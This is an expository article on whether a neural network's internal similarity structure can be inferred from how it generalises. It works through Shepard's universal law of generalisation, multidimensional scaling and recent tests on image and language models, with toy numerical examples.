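# Inferring a neural network's internal similarity structure from how it generalises

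## What is inferred, and from which behaviour?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network gives the desired responses to a set of examples. Generalisation is the carrying-over of what the network has learned to inputs outside that set. Learned responses usually carry over more strongly to some inputs than to others. For example, a network that has learned a response to a green patch may give nearly the same response to a yellow-green patch and hardly any to a red one.

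Psychologists found the same unevenness in animals and people, and treated it as evidence of which things a learner finds alike. By the same reasoning, if what a network learns about green carries over to yellow-green but barely to red, the network probably represents green as more similar to yellow-green than to red. This draws a conclusion about the inside of the network from its responses alone. Whether the inference is sound depends a good deal on what "similar inside" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and two things can be similar in one sense but not in another.

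### Layers, activations and distances

A network computes in stages called layers, each of which turns the numbers produced by the previous layer into new ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, writes a network with L layers as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. A layer consists of units, and the number that a unit produces for a given input is its activation. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The readout is whatever comes after the chosen layer and turns the representation into a response. In the simplest case, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

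In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) describe a space with one coordinate per unit, in which each activity vector is a point. A layer's representational geometry consists of the distances and angles between these points.

Suppose a layer has only three units (real ones often have thousands) and produces these activations for three colour patches:

- green: (4, 1, 0)
- yellow-green: (3, 2, 0)
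- red: (0, 1, 4)

The ordinary, or Euclidean, distance between two patches is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their vectors, taken unit by unit. Green and yellow-green differ by 1, −1 and 0, so their distance is √2, about 1.4. Green and red differ by 4, 0 and −4, which gives √32, about 5.7.

Other measures are also common. *Tutorial 1*, a Neuromatch Academy teaching notebook by Taylor and Ying, uses the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two vectors. It ignores the overall strength of the activity and compares only its profile across units. The dot product multiplies the vectors unit by unit and adds up the products. Unlike the other two, it measures similarity rather than difference.

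| Pair | Euclidean distance | Correlation distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, yellow-green | 1.4 | 0.11 | 14 |
| green, red | 5.7 | 1.85 | 1 |
| yellow-green, red | 5.1 | 2.00 | 2 |

Green and red are the furthest apart by Euclidean distance, but yellow-green and red are the furthest apart by correlation distance. A description of "the network's similarity structure" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the measure.

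*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method of that name for neuroscience. The method computes such a table for each of two systems and compares the tables, without having to match the units of one system to those of the other. The tables can come from a brain region, a layer of a model or behaviour. For behaviour, the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, lists dissimilarity judgements, confusion frequencies and reaction times as possible data.

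### The generalisation gradient

The standard behavioural measurement comes from work with pigeons. Blough, in *Avian Visual Cognition*, treats a 1956 experiment by Guttman and Kalish as the prototype. They rewarded birds for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, then stopped the rewards and recorded the pecking at 11 wavelengths. Because the rewards had been intermittent, the birds kept pecking long after they stopped, which left time to measure stable rates. The resulting curve, called a generalisation gradient, plots the strength of the learned response against how far each test input differs from the trained one. Shepard (1987), who proposed that such curves fall off exponentially with distance in a psychological space, also counts the probability and speed of a response as usable measures.

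An experimenter can apply the same procedure to the colour network. Suppose all its readout weights start at zero, so that it responds with 0 to every patch. The experimenter then trains it to respond with 1 to green, keeping the earlier layers fixed and making the smallest change to the readout weights that produces this response. The new weights are green's activation vector divided by 17, its dot product with itself. The response to yellow-green is then 14/17, or 0.82, and the response to red is 1/17, or 0.06. Plotted in order, the responses 1, 0.82 and 0.06 form a generalisation gradient, and each is a dot product from the table divided by 17.

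Here the behaviour does reflect internal similarity, but only under one particular measure, which depends on the readout. Taylor and Ying point out that the relevant measure is the dot product for linear regression and Euclidean distance for a radial-basis readout, whose response depends on how far an input lies from certain stored points. An experimenter who has only the curve and doesn't know the type of readout can't tell which measure the curve reflects.

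A single generalisation gradient also reveals little of the similarity structure. Blough considers it adequate when stimuli vary along one dimension and a rough idea of their similarity is enough, but quite limited as a general tool. The gradient around green fills in one row of the similarity table, which shows how similar each test colour is to green but not how similar the test colours are to each other. A bluer shade and a yellower shade might draw equal responses yet be very different from each other, because they lie on opposite sides of green. Filling in the other rows requires a separate lesson for each colour. This is practical with a network because the experimenter can restore its old weights before each new lesson, which is impossible with a pigeon.

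### Responses as they stand, and responses that change

Two kinds of behaviour can serve as evidence. Fixed-weight generalisation is how a trained network responds to new inputs when its weights don't change. Update generalisation is how further training on some inputs changes the network's responses to others. The two usually differ, but they coincide in the colour example because every response was 0 before the lesson.

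If earlier training has instead left the readout with weights (0, 0, 0.2), the network initially responds with 0 to green, 0 to yellow-green and 0.8 to red. The same lesson about green now produces final responses of 1 to green, 0.82 to yellow-green and 0.86 to red. Someone who measured only these final responses might conclude that the network represents red as a little closer to green than yellow-green is. Comparing them with the initial responses shows that the lesson raised the response to yellow-green by 0.82 and the response to red by only 0.06, since most of the response to red was already there.

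Fixed-weight evidence needs the least access to the network. Klabunde and colleagues note that many output-based measures work on a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. If a classifier returns a probability for each category, every input yields a graded response. If it returns only the winning category, the experimenter has to recover the gradations from how often it confuses categories over many inputs.

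Collecting update evidence requires fine-tuning a network (training an already trained network further) and querying it before and after. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this. Some developers keep the weights private but let customers fine-tune a model through a hosted service, which is enough for the before-and-after comparison, though the customer may have little control over how the training runs. Klabunde and colleagues, however, class weight gradients as information that only white-box access, meaning access to the network's internals, can supply.

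### Three meanings of internal similarity

The most familiar meaning of internal similarity is distance between activations. These distances are specific to a layer and a measure, as the colour table showed, and also to a set of inputs. Taylor and Ying compare two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, one of which was also trained on digits with small alterations meant to cause errors. The two networks have very similar dissimilarity tables for ordinary digits. On 50 digits altered to mislead whichever network was being tested, the ordinary network got 60% right and the other got 98%. The tables for ordinary digits don't show this difference.

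Similarity of weight gradients concerns learning. For a given input, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights is a vector that records how much the output would change if each weight increased by a tiny amount. This is unrelated to the generalisation gradient. When two inputs have gradients that point the same way, a training step that raises the response to one also raises the response to the other. The dot product of the two gradients is called the tangent kernel in the theoretical literature. In the colour network, only the readout learns, so the gradient for a patch is its activation vector, and gradient similarity is the same as the dot product of activations. If the earlier layers also learn, the gradient has an additional component for each of their weights, and the two measures can differ.

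Under readout-weighted similarity, a difference between two representations matters only to the extent that it changes the response. If the colour network's readout has weights (0, 1, 0), it passes on only the middle unit's activation. Green and red then both produce a response of 1, while yellow-green produces 2. Green and red are therefore identical for this readout, although by Euclidean distance they are the furthest apart of any pair in the table.

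An inference from behaviour may succeed for one of these and fail for another, as a small change to the colour network shows. Suppose we multiply the middle unit's activation by 10 and divide the other two by 10, then divide the middle readout weight by 10 and multiply the others by 10. The changes cancel, so the network responds to every possible input exactly as before. However, its activation vectors are now (0.4, 10, 0) for green, (0.3, 20, 0) for yellow-green and (0, 10, 0.4) for red. Green was closer to yellow-green than to red, but it is now 0.6 from red and 10 from yellow-green.

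The two networks compute the same function, so no amount of querying will distinguish them. Evidence gathered with the weights fixed can therefore reveal the readout-weighted similarity, which they share, but not which of the two activation geometries is present. A lesson does distinguish them. Under the same smallest-change rule, teaching green raises the response to yellow-green by 0.82 and to red by 0.06 in the original network, and by about 2.0 and 1.0 in the rescaled one. In this toy case, lessons on each colour in turn would recover the whole Euclidean table, up to an overall scale, provided we know that only the readout learned. If every layer learns, the changes in response reflect gradient similarity, and inferring distances at a particular layer requires a further assumption about how gradient similarity relates to those distances.

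### Why use behaviour at all?

Outsiders do not have the weights of many commercial models. They can only query these models and sometimes fine-tune them, so they have to infer the internal geometry from behaviour. Anyone with the weights can record the activations and compute the distances directly, which seems to make this inference unnecessary.

The other reason, which applies even when a network's activations can be read directly, is that a measured distance may play no part in what the network does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which a two-layer linear network can solve a given task with minimal error. For a network that learns the places of items in a hierarchy, they picked a perfect solution in which the hidden-layer representations of the items trace the outline of an elephant. The similarity table of that layer has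 plenty of structure, but none of it is connected with the hierarchy, so a researcher who measured those distances would learn nothing from them about the task.

A network's similarity table can vary without changing its behaviour, but how often this happens in trained networks is a separate question. Braun and colleagues also show that certain constraints prevent this variation. If the weights are as small overall as the task allows, the training data alone determine the table. Still, the variation is not confined to networks built to exhibit it. Chung and Abbott review theoretical work in which each category of object occupies a cloud of points, and clouds of different size and dimension can be equally separable because a change in size can offset a change in dimension.

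Idle distances of this kind never affect a response, so behaviour filters them out and cannot be used to recover them. If a deterministic network responds differently to two inputs, their activation vectors must differ at every layer before the output, though the responses don't show by how much. If it responds identically, the vectors may coincide or lie far apart, so identical responses are weak evidence of internal similarity. Inferring graded distances from graded responses requires assuming a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among the responses match relations among the internal states.

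Measuring more varied responses narrows the gap. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity between two models as the extreme case of functional similarity, where the task is to reconstruct the input itself. On any coarser task, two models can give the same responses but discard different irrelevant details. Likewise, the colour network's single number per patch reveals little about its three activations, and a readout with several independent outputs would reveal more. Few experiments on real networks come close to requiring full reconstruction of the input, so the geometry they can recover is mostly the part that affects the responses they measure.

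## How did psychologists recover a similarity space from responses?

Psychologists who studied pigeons and people in the 1950s could not measure internal activations, so they had to infer internal distances from responses alone. Physical measurements were a poor guide to these distances. Violet and red lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people find them more alike than either is to green. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 1994) gives a second example: generalisation is stronger between rectangles whose orientations differ by 90 degrees than between rectangles whose orientations differ by slightly less. If we plot responses against wavelength or angle, the curve therefore falls and then rises again. Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Stanford, worked out how to use the responses to find an arrangement of the items in which the response always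 falls as distance increases.

### From response frequencies to a map

The procedure starts with a table whose cells give the probability that a response learned to one item occurs when another appears. The data can come from generalisation experiments, such as Guttman and Kalish's with pigeons, or from identification experiments, in which the learner must give each item a different response and the experimenter counts the confusions. In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (2018, first published in 2003), Chater and Vitányi describe identification as the setting most closely associated with Shepard's law.

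The second step turns the table into symmetric similarities. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, give the formula that Shepard used:

s_ij = √(p_ij · p_ji / (p_ii · p_jj))

Here p_ij is the probability that the learner gives the response learned for item i when shown item j. Suppose a learner gives the "green" response to 90% of green patches and 50% of yellow-green ones, and the "yellow-green" response to 80% of yellow-green patches and 40% of green ones. The similarity of the two colours is √(0.5 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.8)), or about 0.53. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself.

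The third step is non-metric multidimensional scaling, which places the items as points in a space. "Non-metric" means that only the order of the similarities counts. The most similar pair should end up closest together, the next most similar pair second closest, and so on. A computer starts from a provisional arrangement, compares the order of the distances between points with the order of the similarities, and shifts the points to reduce the mismatch, which researchers call stress. It stops when further shifts no longer reduce the stress. The experimenter tries spaces with different numbers of dimensions and keeps the one with the fewest that still fits acceptably.

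The experimenter plots the similarity of each pair against its distance in the new space only after recovering that space. Shepard did this with Guttman and Kalish's pigeon data and with Ekman's 1954 data on how similar people found 14 spectral colours. Both curves were close to an exponential decay with one adjustable number. He later found the same form for shapes, speech sounds and Morse code signals.

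Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed this form as a general law:

g = exp(−kd)

Here g is the strength of generalisation, d is the distance in the recovered space, and k is a positive number that sets how steeply the curve falls. The table gives values for two choices of k. The last column shows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, the main alternative to the law.

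| Distance d | exp(−0.5d) | exp(−d) | Gaussian, exp(−d²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

On an exponential curve, each unit of distance reduces the response by the same proportion. A Gaussian curve is flatter near the trained item and then drops much faster. Scaling recovers only relative distances, because doubling every distance and halving the exponential's decay rate k leaves the predicted responses the same. It can show that one pair is twice as far apart as another, but the distances have no absolute unit, so they can't be compared between learners.

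### Is the argument circular?

The distances come from the same responses that the law is supposed to explain. The scaling procedure looks for an arrangement in which responses fall as distance grows, so the fall itself is not a discovery, though its shape can be.

If three tones, A, B and C, are evenly spaced along a line and neighbouring tones have a similarity of 0.5, then any similarity below 0.5 between A and C is consistent with the ranking. C is twice as far from A as B is, so the similarity of A and C would be 0.25 on an exponential curve, 0 on a straight line, and about 0.06 on a Gaussian. The measured similarity of A and C can therefore count against any of these curves, even though all the distances came from the ranking.

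With more items, the ranking constrains the distances more tightly. Fourteen colours form 91 pairs, and their positions in a plane take 28 coordinates. Shifting, turning or resizing the whole arrangement doesn't change the ranking, which removes four degrees of freedom and leaves 24. Most orderings of the 91 distances don't match any arrangement of 14 points in a plane.

This protection depends on keeping the number of dimensions low. With one fewer dimension than there are items, scaling can satisfy any ranking. Extra dimensions also make the shape of the curve harder to determine. Suppose the three tones form a right angle with B at the corner. A and C are now √2 apart instead of 2, and a Gaussian curve gives them a similarity of 0.25. The same responses therefore fit either an exponential curve with the tones on a straight line or a Gaussian curve with the tones on a bent one. This also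 works for longer rows of tones, but each additional tone requires a turn into a new dimension. The experimenter rules out such arrangements by preferring the smallest adequate space, but a learner's internal arrangement might use more dimensions than that.

Some evidence from outside the fitting supports the results. The human colour data contained no wavelengths, yet the 14 points fell close to the colour circle Newton had described, with violet near red. The pigeon data covered too narrow a range of wavelengths to reveal a circle. Shepard also cites checks he made in 1962 and 1965, which confirmed that the data, not the scaling method, determine the shape of the curve.

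So the law can fail if no arrangement in a few dimensions reproduces the ranking, or if one does but the curve is straight or bell-shaped. Neither result would show that the learner lacks internal distances, since it might use them in some other way. A good fit shows only that the responses behave as if they depended on distances in a small space, not that the brain contains such a space.

### Why an exponential?

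Shepard also offered a reason to expect this shape. A bird that has found one worm good to eat doesn't know how different another worm can be and still be good to eat. In Shepard's terms, the first worm lies in a "consequential region" of the bird's psychological space, but the bird doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. It should respond to a second worm according to the probability that the region also contains that worm.

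In one dimension the region is an interval. If it has length s and contains the trained item, and every position that does so is equally likely, it also contains an item at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is greater than s. An interval of length 4 reaches an item at distance 1 in three positions out of four. The learner doesn't know s, so it averages over all lengths, weighting each by its probability p(s):

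g(d) = ∫ p(s) (1 − d/s) ds, taken over all s greater than d

Suppose lengths 2 and 6 are equally likely. Generalisation is then 0.67 at distance 1, 0.33 at distance 2, 0.25 at distance 3 and 0.17 at distance 4. The curve drops steeply while both intervals contribute and more gently once only the long one does. For any mixture of lengths, the second derivative of g is p(d)/d, which is never negative, so the curve can flatten with distance but can't steepen.

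An exact exponential requires a particular p(s). Suppose the learner initially knows only the average length of such intervals. The maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least beyond that average, gives a length s a probability proportional to exp(−ks). Longer intervals are more likely to cover any given point, in proportion to their length, so finding the trained item inside the region multiplies this by s. The result is p(s) = k²s·exp(−ks), and the integral is then exactly exp(−kd). Shepard and Kannappan restate in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that other reasonable choices of p(s) give an approximately exponential curve.

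The same reasoning suggests how distances along several dimensions should combine. If regions that are long in one dimension tend to be long in the other, Shepard derives roughly Euclidean distance. If the two extents are uncorrelated, he derives city-block distance, which is the sum of the differences along each dimension. Two items that differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on the other are 5 units apart in Euclidean distance and 7 in city-block distance. Psychologists had already found that people treat some pairs of dimensions as a single whole, which suits Euclidean distance, and others as separate, which suits city-block distance.

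Shepard and Kannappan implemented the idea in a small network. Twenty input units represented twenty stimuli in a row, and each hidden unit represented a possible region, with higher units covering wider ranges and receiving weaker connections. After the network was trained on stimulus 10 alone, its response fell off exponentially on either side. More training raised the curve by a constant factor without changing its shape. The simulation shows that simple units can implement the theory, but because Shepard and Kannappan wired in the candidate regions by hand, it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar.

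In a further simulation they also let the connections into the hidden units change. They trained the network on ten responses in turn, for 400 rounds each, to give each response only to stimuli 10 to 14. When the network then learned a new response to stimulus 10 alone, the curve dropped more sharply at the edges of the old group, because the earlier learning had stretched the space there. A similarity space recovered from responses therefore describes a learner at one stage of its training.

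Shepard's derivation assumes a space and covers only one trained item and one new one. A later Bayesian version, which Marjieh and colleagues trace to Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), relaxes both restrictions. The learner considers a set of candidate regions and weights each by its prior probability times the probability of the examples if that region were the true one. If the examples are random draws from a region of size |h|, each has probability 1/|h|, and n of them have probability 1/|h|ⁿ. Small regions that contain all the examples therefore gain weight quickly, an effect known as the size principle. One example favours a region of size 10 over one of size 40 by a factor of 4, and four examples favour it by a factor of 256.

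Suppose a doctor knows that hormone levels of 52 and 60 are healthy. A level of 70 might well be healthy too. If two more healthy patients have levels of 55 and 57, a level of 70 is less likely to be healthy, even though both new values are closer to 70 than 52 is. The generalisation gradient has narrowed without any change in the similarity space. An experimenter who trains a learner on several examples can't read distances directly off the gradient, because its width also depends on the number and spread of the examples.

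The candidates do not have to be regions of a space. Someone who knows that 60 fits a hidden mathematical rule should guess 50 before 51, because 50 shares more mathematical properties with 60, even though 51 is closer in size. A plot of the responses against numerical distance would therefore be jagged. Shepard's smooth curve appears in the special case where the candidates are connected regions and each region's weight depends only on its size.

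Chater and Vitányi doubt that a sentence or the plot of *Hamlet* can be a point in a Euclidean space, so they define the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of one into a description of the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart when compared pixel by pixel but very close by this measure, because a very short program can swap black and white. They prove that, with a probability that approaches 1, confusion between randomly chosen items falls exponentially with this distance, provided that a computer could calculate the confusion probabilities.

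This definition avoids the circularity because the distance doesn't come from the responses, and it extends the law to more kinds of items. But it doesn't provide a way to recover a particular learner's similarity space. No program can compute the shortest program for every pair of items, and by design, the measure doesn't account for the limits of any real cognitive system.

### Does a gradient measure what the learner can tell apart?

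An older dispute was about what causes gradients. Pavlov thought that similar stimuli excite neighbouring places in the cortex and that excitation spreads between them. On that view, a gradient reflects an internal map fairly directly. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* contrasts this with an account it attributes to Lashley and Wade, who criticised Pavlov's theory in 1946. They tied generalisation to imperfect learning, so further training should improve memory of the trained stimulus and reduce the response to others. If they were right, the same internal map could produce a broad gradient early in training and a narrow one later.

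Guttman and Kalish tested a related idea in 1956, that a pigeon responds to a new colour because it can't tell that colour from the trained one. If so, gradients should be steeper in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons discriminate wavelengths better, but Guttman and Kalish didn't find this pattern. Honig and Urcuioli were still discussing how a gradient's slope relates to discriminability when they reviewed the field 25 years later. Later measurements on pigeons did find consistent differences in slope between regions of the spectrum, so slope and discriminability may not be wholly independent.

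Shepard replied that generalisation is "not a failure of discrimination". We can easily tell a red apple from a green one and still expect both to be edible. In his theory, the learner recognises the difference but judges that the two items probably belong to the same kind. I think a learner with sharp senses can therefore still show a broad generalisation gradient.

The reply also limits what the method can recover. The learner treats two items that are close together in the recovered space as the same kind of thing, but it may still tell them apart easily.

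The distinction between confusing two items and generalising across them may also explain the main exceptions to the law. Chater and Vitányi note that many identification experiments yield a Gaussian curve instead of an exponential one, and Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, also describes the Gaussian as the usual exception. Chater and Vitányi think it plausible that the Gaussian appears when items are hard to tell apart, and the exponential when perception isn't the limiting factor. This is reasonable, but it makes the law harder to refute unless the experimenter first checks, in a separate test, whether the learner can tell the items apart. Chater and Vitányi add that comparisons between fitted curves are often inconclusive even with a lot of data.

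### What if similarity runs more strongly one way?

Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments can be asymmetric. In his best-known example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. No arrangement of points can reproduce such ratings by distance alone, because the distance from A to B is always the same as the distance from B to A. Tversky proposed that people judge similarity by adding up the features two things share and subtracting the features distinctive of each, with different weights for the two sets of distinctive features.

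Shepard's second step removes asymmetries before the scaling begins. This is justified if the asymmetries arise because the learner favours some responses, so that each probability is a symmetric similarity multiplied by one factor for the first item and another for the second. These factors cancel exactly in the formula for s_ij, leaving the symmetric similarity. The assumption can be tested, because for any three items it requires the product of the probabilities from A to B, B to C and C to A to equal the product in the opposite direction. If the products differ, the asymmetry belongs to particular pairs, and the formula hides it.

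Chater and Vitányi attribute many asymmetries to memory, which blurs complex details. People misremember a wobbly street plan as a grid of right angles more readily than the reverse. They regard such asymmetries as a side effect and assume symmetry in their own theory.

The Bayesian version allows generalisation to be asymmetric. Generalisation from A to B depends on how much of the weight of the candidate regions containing A belongs to regions that also contain B. If regions containing both have a total weight of 3, regions with only A have 1 and regions with only B have 6, generalisation from A to B is 3/4 and from B to A is 3/9. Both numbers come from the same set of regions, so an asymmetric table of responses is compatible with a stable internal structure, but that structure has to include more than distances.

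### A test on natural images

Most of the evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli, partly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Marjieh and colleagues tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 images in each set. They used 214,200 existing similarity judgements of pairs of images and collected 390,819 new judgements about generalisation from 2,406 people in the United States. For example, the new question asked people how likely it was that, if the animal in one image had a certain enzyme, the animal in the other had it too. The enzyme was fictitious, so that nobody could answer from technical knowledge. Both kinds of judgement used a scale from 0 to 10.

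They converted the answers to similarities, placed each set of images in a four-dimensional space by non-metric scaling, and fitted several curves to the results. These included an exponential with an adjustable height and floor, a straight line, a quadratic, and a curve that could take almost any smooth shape. The table gives the share of the variation in the scores that three of these curves explained.

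| Judgement and images | Straight line | Exponential | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 0.784 | 0.854 | 0.858 |
| Similarity, fruits | 0.441 | 0.575 | 0.581 |
| Similarity, vegetables | 0.509 | 0.645 | 0.649 |
| Generalisation, animals | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Generalisation, fruits | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.322 |
| Generalisation, vegetables | 0.184 | 0.202 | 0.209 |

The flexible curve barely improved on the exponential, so a better formula could have captured little more. The low figures for generalisation partly reflect noise. When Marjieh and colleagues randomly split the ratings for each pair of vegetables into two halves, the scores from each half correlated at only 0.19.

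The evidence supports a curve that flattens with distance more strongly than it supports an exponential in particular. For the generalisation judgements, the exponential fit better than the straight line by only about two percentage points, and the quadratic did nearly as well as the exponential throughout. The curve fitted for vegetables also had a floor of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas exp(−kd) falls towards zero. Even very dissimilar vegetables therefore kept a substantial expected chance of sharing the enzyme.

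This test avoids the simplest form of circularity because it uses non-metric scaling and compares competing curves, so nothing in the procedure favours an exponential over other falling curves. However, the distances and scores in each plot still come from the same judgements. A stricter test would use distances from the similarity question to predict the answers about enzymes. Scores from the two questions partly agree, with correlations of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. With an artificial network, the experimenter can separate distances and responses completely by taking the distances from its activations and the responses from its output.

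## Do neural networks' graded responses match their internal distances?

A direct test of whether a network's graded responses match its internal distances must measure both in the same network. Many studies that look like tests replace one of these measurements, usually with human judgements or physical differences between the inputs. These studies can show that a network resembles people or that its responses are orderly, but not that its behaviour reveals its own internal geometry.

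### Image classifiers

In *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, an early attempt, Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) measured both graded responses and internal distances in one network. They trained AlexNet, one of the first successful deep image classifiers, on photographs of clear and camouflaged animals in 15 categories, with one unit per category in its last layer. For a photograph of a bear, they treated the activation of the bear unit as the response and located the photograph in a three-dimensional summary of all 15 activations.

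When Rustom and colleagues measured distances from the middle of each category's cluster, the plot split into two branches, one where the response fell with distance and one where it rose. A likely reason is that the bear unit's activation is itself one of the 15 numbers that define a photograph's position. Moving away from the middle can raise or lower that activation, and the distance grows either way. They then searched the space for other centres from which the response would fall steadily. The resulting curves were close to straight lines, unlike the exponential curves of Shepard's law. This is weak support for the inference, because they chose the centres to produce a falling curve and calculated the distances partly from the responses themselves.

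*Generalization Gradients in Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025), a conference abstract, compared distances between activations in a range of vision models with people's similarity scores, using natural images that Marjieh and colleagues had studied. For most image sets, human similarity fell with model distance roughly as Shepard's law predicts, though the models overestimated the distance between many pairs. This result concerns the models' alignment with people, and a model could arrange images much as people do and still give outputs that don't follow its own distances.

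### What accuracy implies about internal similarity

Even without activations, accuracy on two simple tasks may indicate how far a network's internal similarity extends. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, worked out the connection mathematically. Both tasks present two reference items and a third item, the probe. In the similarity task, the network has to pick the reference closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is the same as one of the references and the network has to pick that one. Nurisso and colleagues assume that the network picks each reference with a probability proportional to its internal similarity to the probe:

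P(pick x₁) = g(x₁, p) / (g(x₁, p) + g(x₂, p))

Here g is the internal similarity between a reference and the probe p. If g were an exact exponential, a steeper curve would improve accuracy on both tasks, because the ratio of two similarities favours the nearer item even when both are tiny. A real network computes similarity with limited precision, so beyond some distance noise hides the differences in similarity. The simplest version of the theory sets g to 1 for items within a resolution distance ε of each other and to 0 for items further apart.

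Let b be the average share of the space that lies within ε of an item. The accuracy on the similarity task, pS, and on the identification task, pI, are then:

pS = 1/2 + b − b² − Var

pI = 1 − b/2

In the identification task, the wrong reference also has a similarity of 1 with probability b. The network then guesses and is wrong half the time. In the similarity task, the network is right whenever exactly one reference is within range of the probe, which has probability 2b(1 − b) if every probe has the same share of the space within range. It guesses when both references are within range or neither is, so adding half of the remaining probability gives an accuracy of 1/2 + b − b². Var is the variance across probes of the share of the space within range, which is above zero when some regions of the space are more crowded than others.

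Suppose Var is 0 and a network identifies the probe correctly 90% of the time. Then b is 0.20, and the predicted accuracy on the similarity task is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.04, or 0.66. If the share is 0.1 for half of the probes and 0.3 for the rest, Var is 0.01 and the prediction drops to 0.65.

| Share within range, b | Identification, pI | Similarity, pS (Var = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
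| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Widening the range makes similarity judgements more accurate and identification steadily less accurate until the range covers half of the space. Beyond that point, both accuracies fall.

The two scores yield a single number for the width of internal similarity and no information about which items are close to which. Even that number depends on the assumed shape of g. Nurisso and colleagues also solved the case of items on a circle whose similarity falls in a straight line to zero at ε:

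pS = 1/2 + b − (3/2 − ln 2)b²

pI = 1 − (1 − ln 2)b

An identification accuracy of 0.90 now implies a b of about 0.33, and the predicted similarity accuracy is 0.74 instead of 0.66. To infer the range from accuracy, an experimenter therefore has to know how similarity declines within it.

Nurisso and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network with 50 inputs and 10 hidden units. Its output for a pair of items is the dot product of their two hidden vectors, with negative values set to zero (ReLU). When they trained it only to reproduce its input, identification improved but similarity judgements did not. When they trained it on the similarity task, with the items arranged in a circle, both scores rose at first. Then the range of similarity narrowed, so identification kept improving while similarity accuracy fell. The straight-line formulas fitted this path well, while the simpler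 ones fitted it only roughly. The network's responses match its internal similarities by design, because they are computed directly from the dot product of the hidden vectors.

In their second test, Nurisso and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, on photographs of 200 bird species, partly to identify species and partly to place evolutionary relatives close together. Giving the second goal more weight generally improved judgements of which species were related but made identification worse. At intermediate thresholds for counting two birds as similar, the gains reached 25% and the losses were typically 10–20%. In a narrow band of thresholds, however, a moderate weight improved both scores. They derived the similarities behind both scores from distances between activations, so this network's answers were not independent of its geometry either.

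The large models did give answers of their own, but Nurisso and colleagues compared those answers with differences between the stimuli. They told three language models the birth years of two people and asked which person was born closer to a third year. Accuracy fell as the third year moved away from the two birth years, which they interpret as a resolution of about 70–80 years. Other kinds of similarity would also make accuracy fall, even with no cut-off. For example, suppose similarity is 1 divided by the gap in years, and a model chooses each person with probability proportional to similarity. If the birth years are 1580 and 1620, the model would be right 75% of the time for the year 1640, where the gaps are 60 and 20 years, and 53% of the time for 1900, where they are 320 and 280.

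Nurisso and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, which accept images and text: Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. One task showed four black shapes near the corners of an image and asked which was closest to a red cross. The models were reliable when the cross was near a shape and much less so when it was far from all four. Another task showed between 4 and 12 coloured squares, each labelled with a letter, and asked for the letter of the square most similar to a target colour. The researchers recorded the score that each model gave to every wrong letter, which is close to measuring a classical generalisation gradient. The scores fell as the hue moved away from the target and then levelled off, in a step for Gemma and gradually for Qwen.

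When the target was one of the colours on display, accuracy fell as the number of squares, n, increased. The theory's formula for several items fitted this decline in both models:

pI = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

With b at 0.2, accuracy drops from 0.90 for two items to 0.45 for ten. These results are good evidence that similarity has a limited range in the models' behaviour. They don't show that the activations have the same range, because hue and calendar years are properties of the stimuli. Nurisso and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated the trade-off itself in large models.

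### Building a space from a model's choices

Researchers can ask a language model about similarity directly and build a similarity space from its answers. In the odd-one-out task, they present three objects and ask which one is least like the other two. They then treat the remaining two as the most similar pair.

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* presents measurements of how people perceive objects and describes a widely used procedure for fitting the space. The procedure starts by giving each object 90 random numbers between 0 and 1. For every triplet, it takes the dot product of each pair, raises e to the power of each result and divides each of these values by their sum, which gives the probability that each pair is the most similar. It then adjusts the objects' numbers to make the recorded choices more probable, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers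 towards zero. Finally, it discards any dimension on which no object scores at least 0.1.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, one for being an animal and one for carrying people, and the current positions are dog (1, 0), horse (1, 1) and car (0, 2). The dot products are 1 for dog and horse, 2 for horse and car, and 0 for dog and car. The fitted model therefore gives dog a 67% chance of being the odd one out, car 24% and horse 9%. If the language model keeps choosing car, the computer might raise the animal scores of dog and horse, or lower car's score for carrying people.

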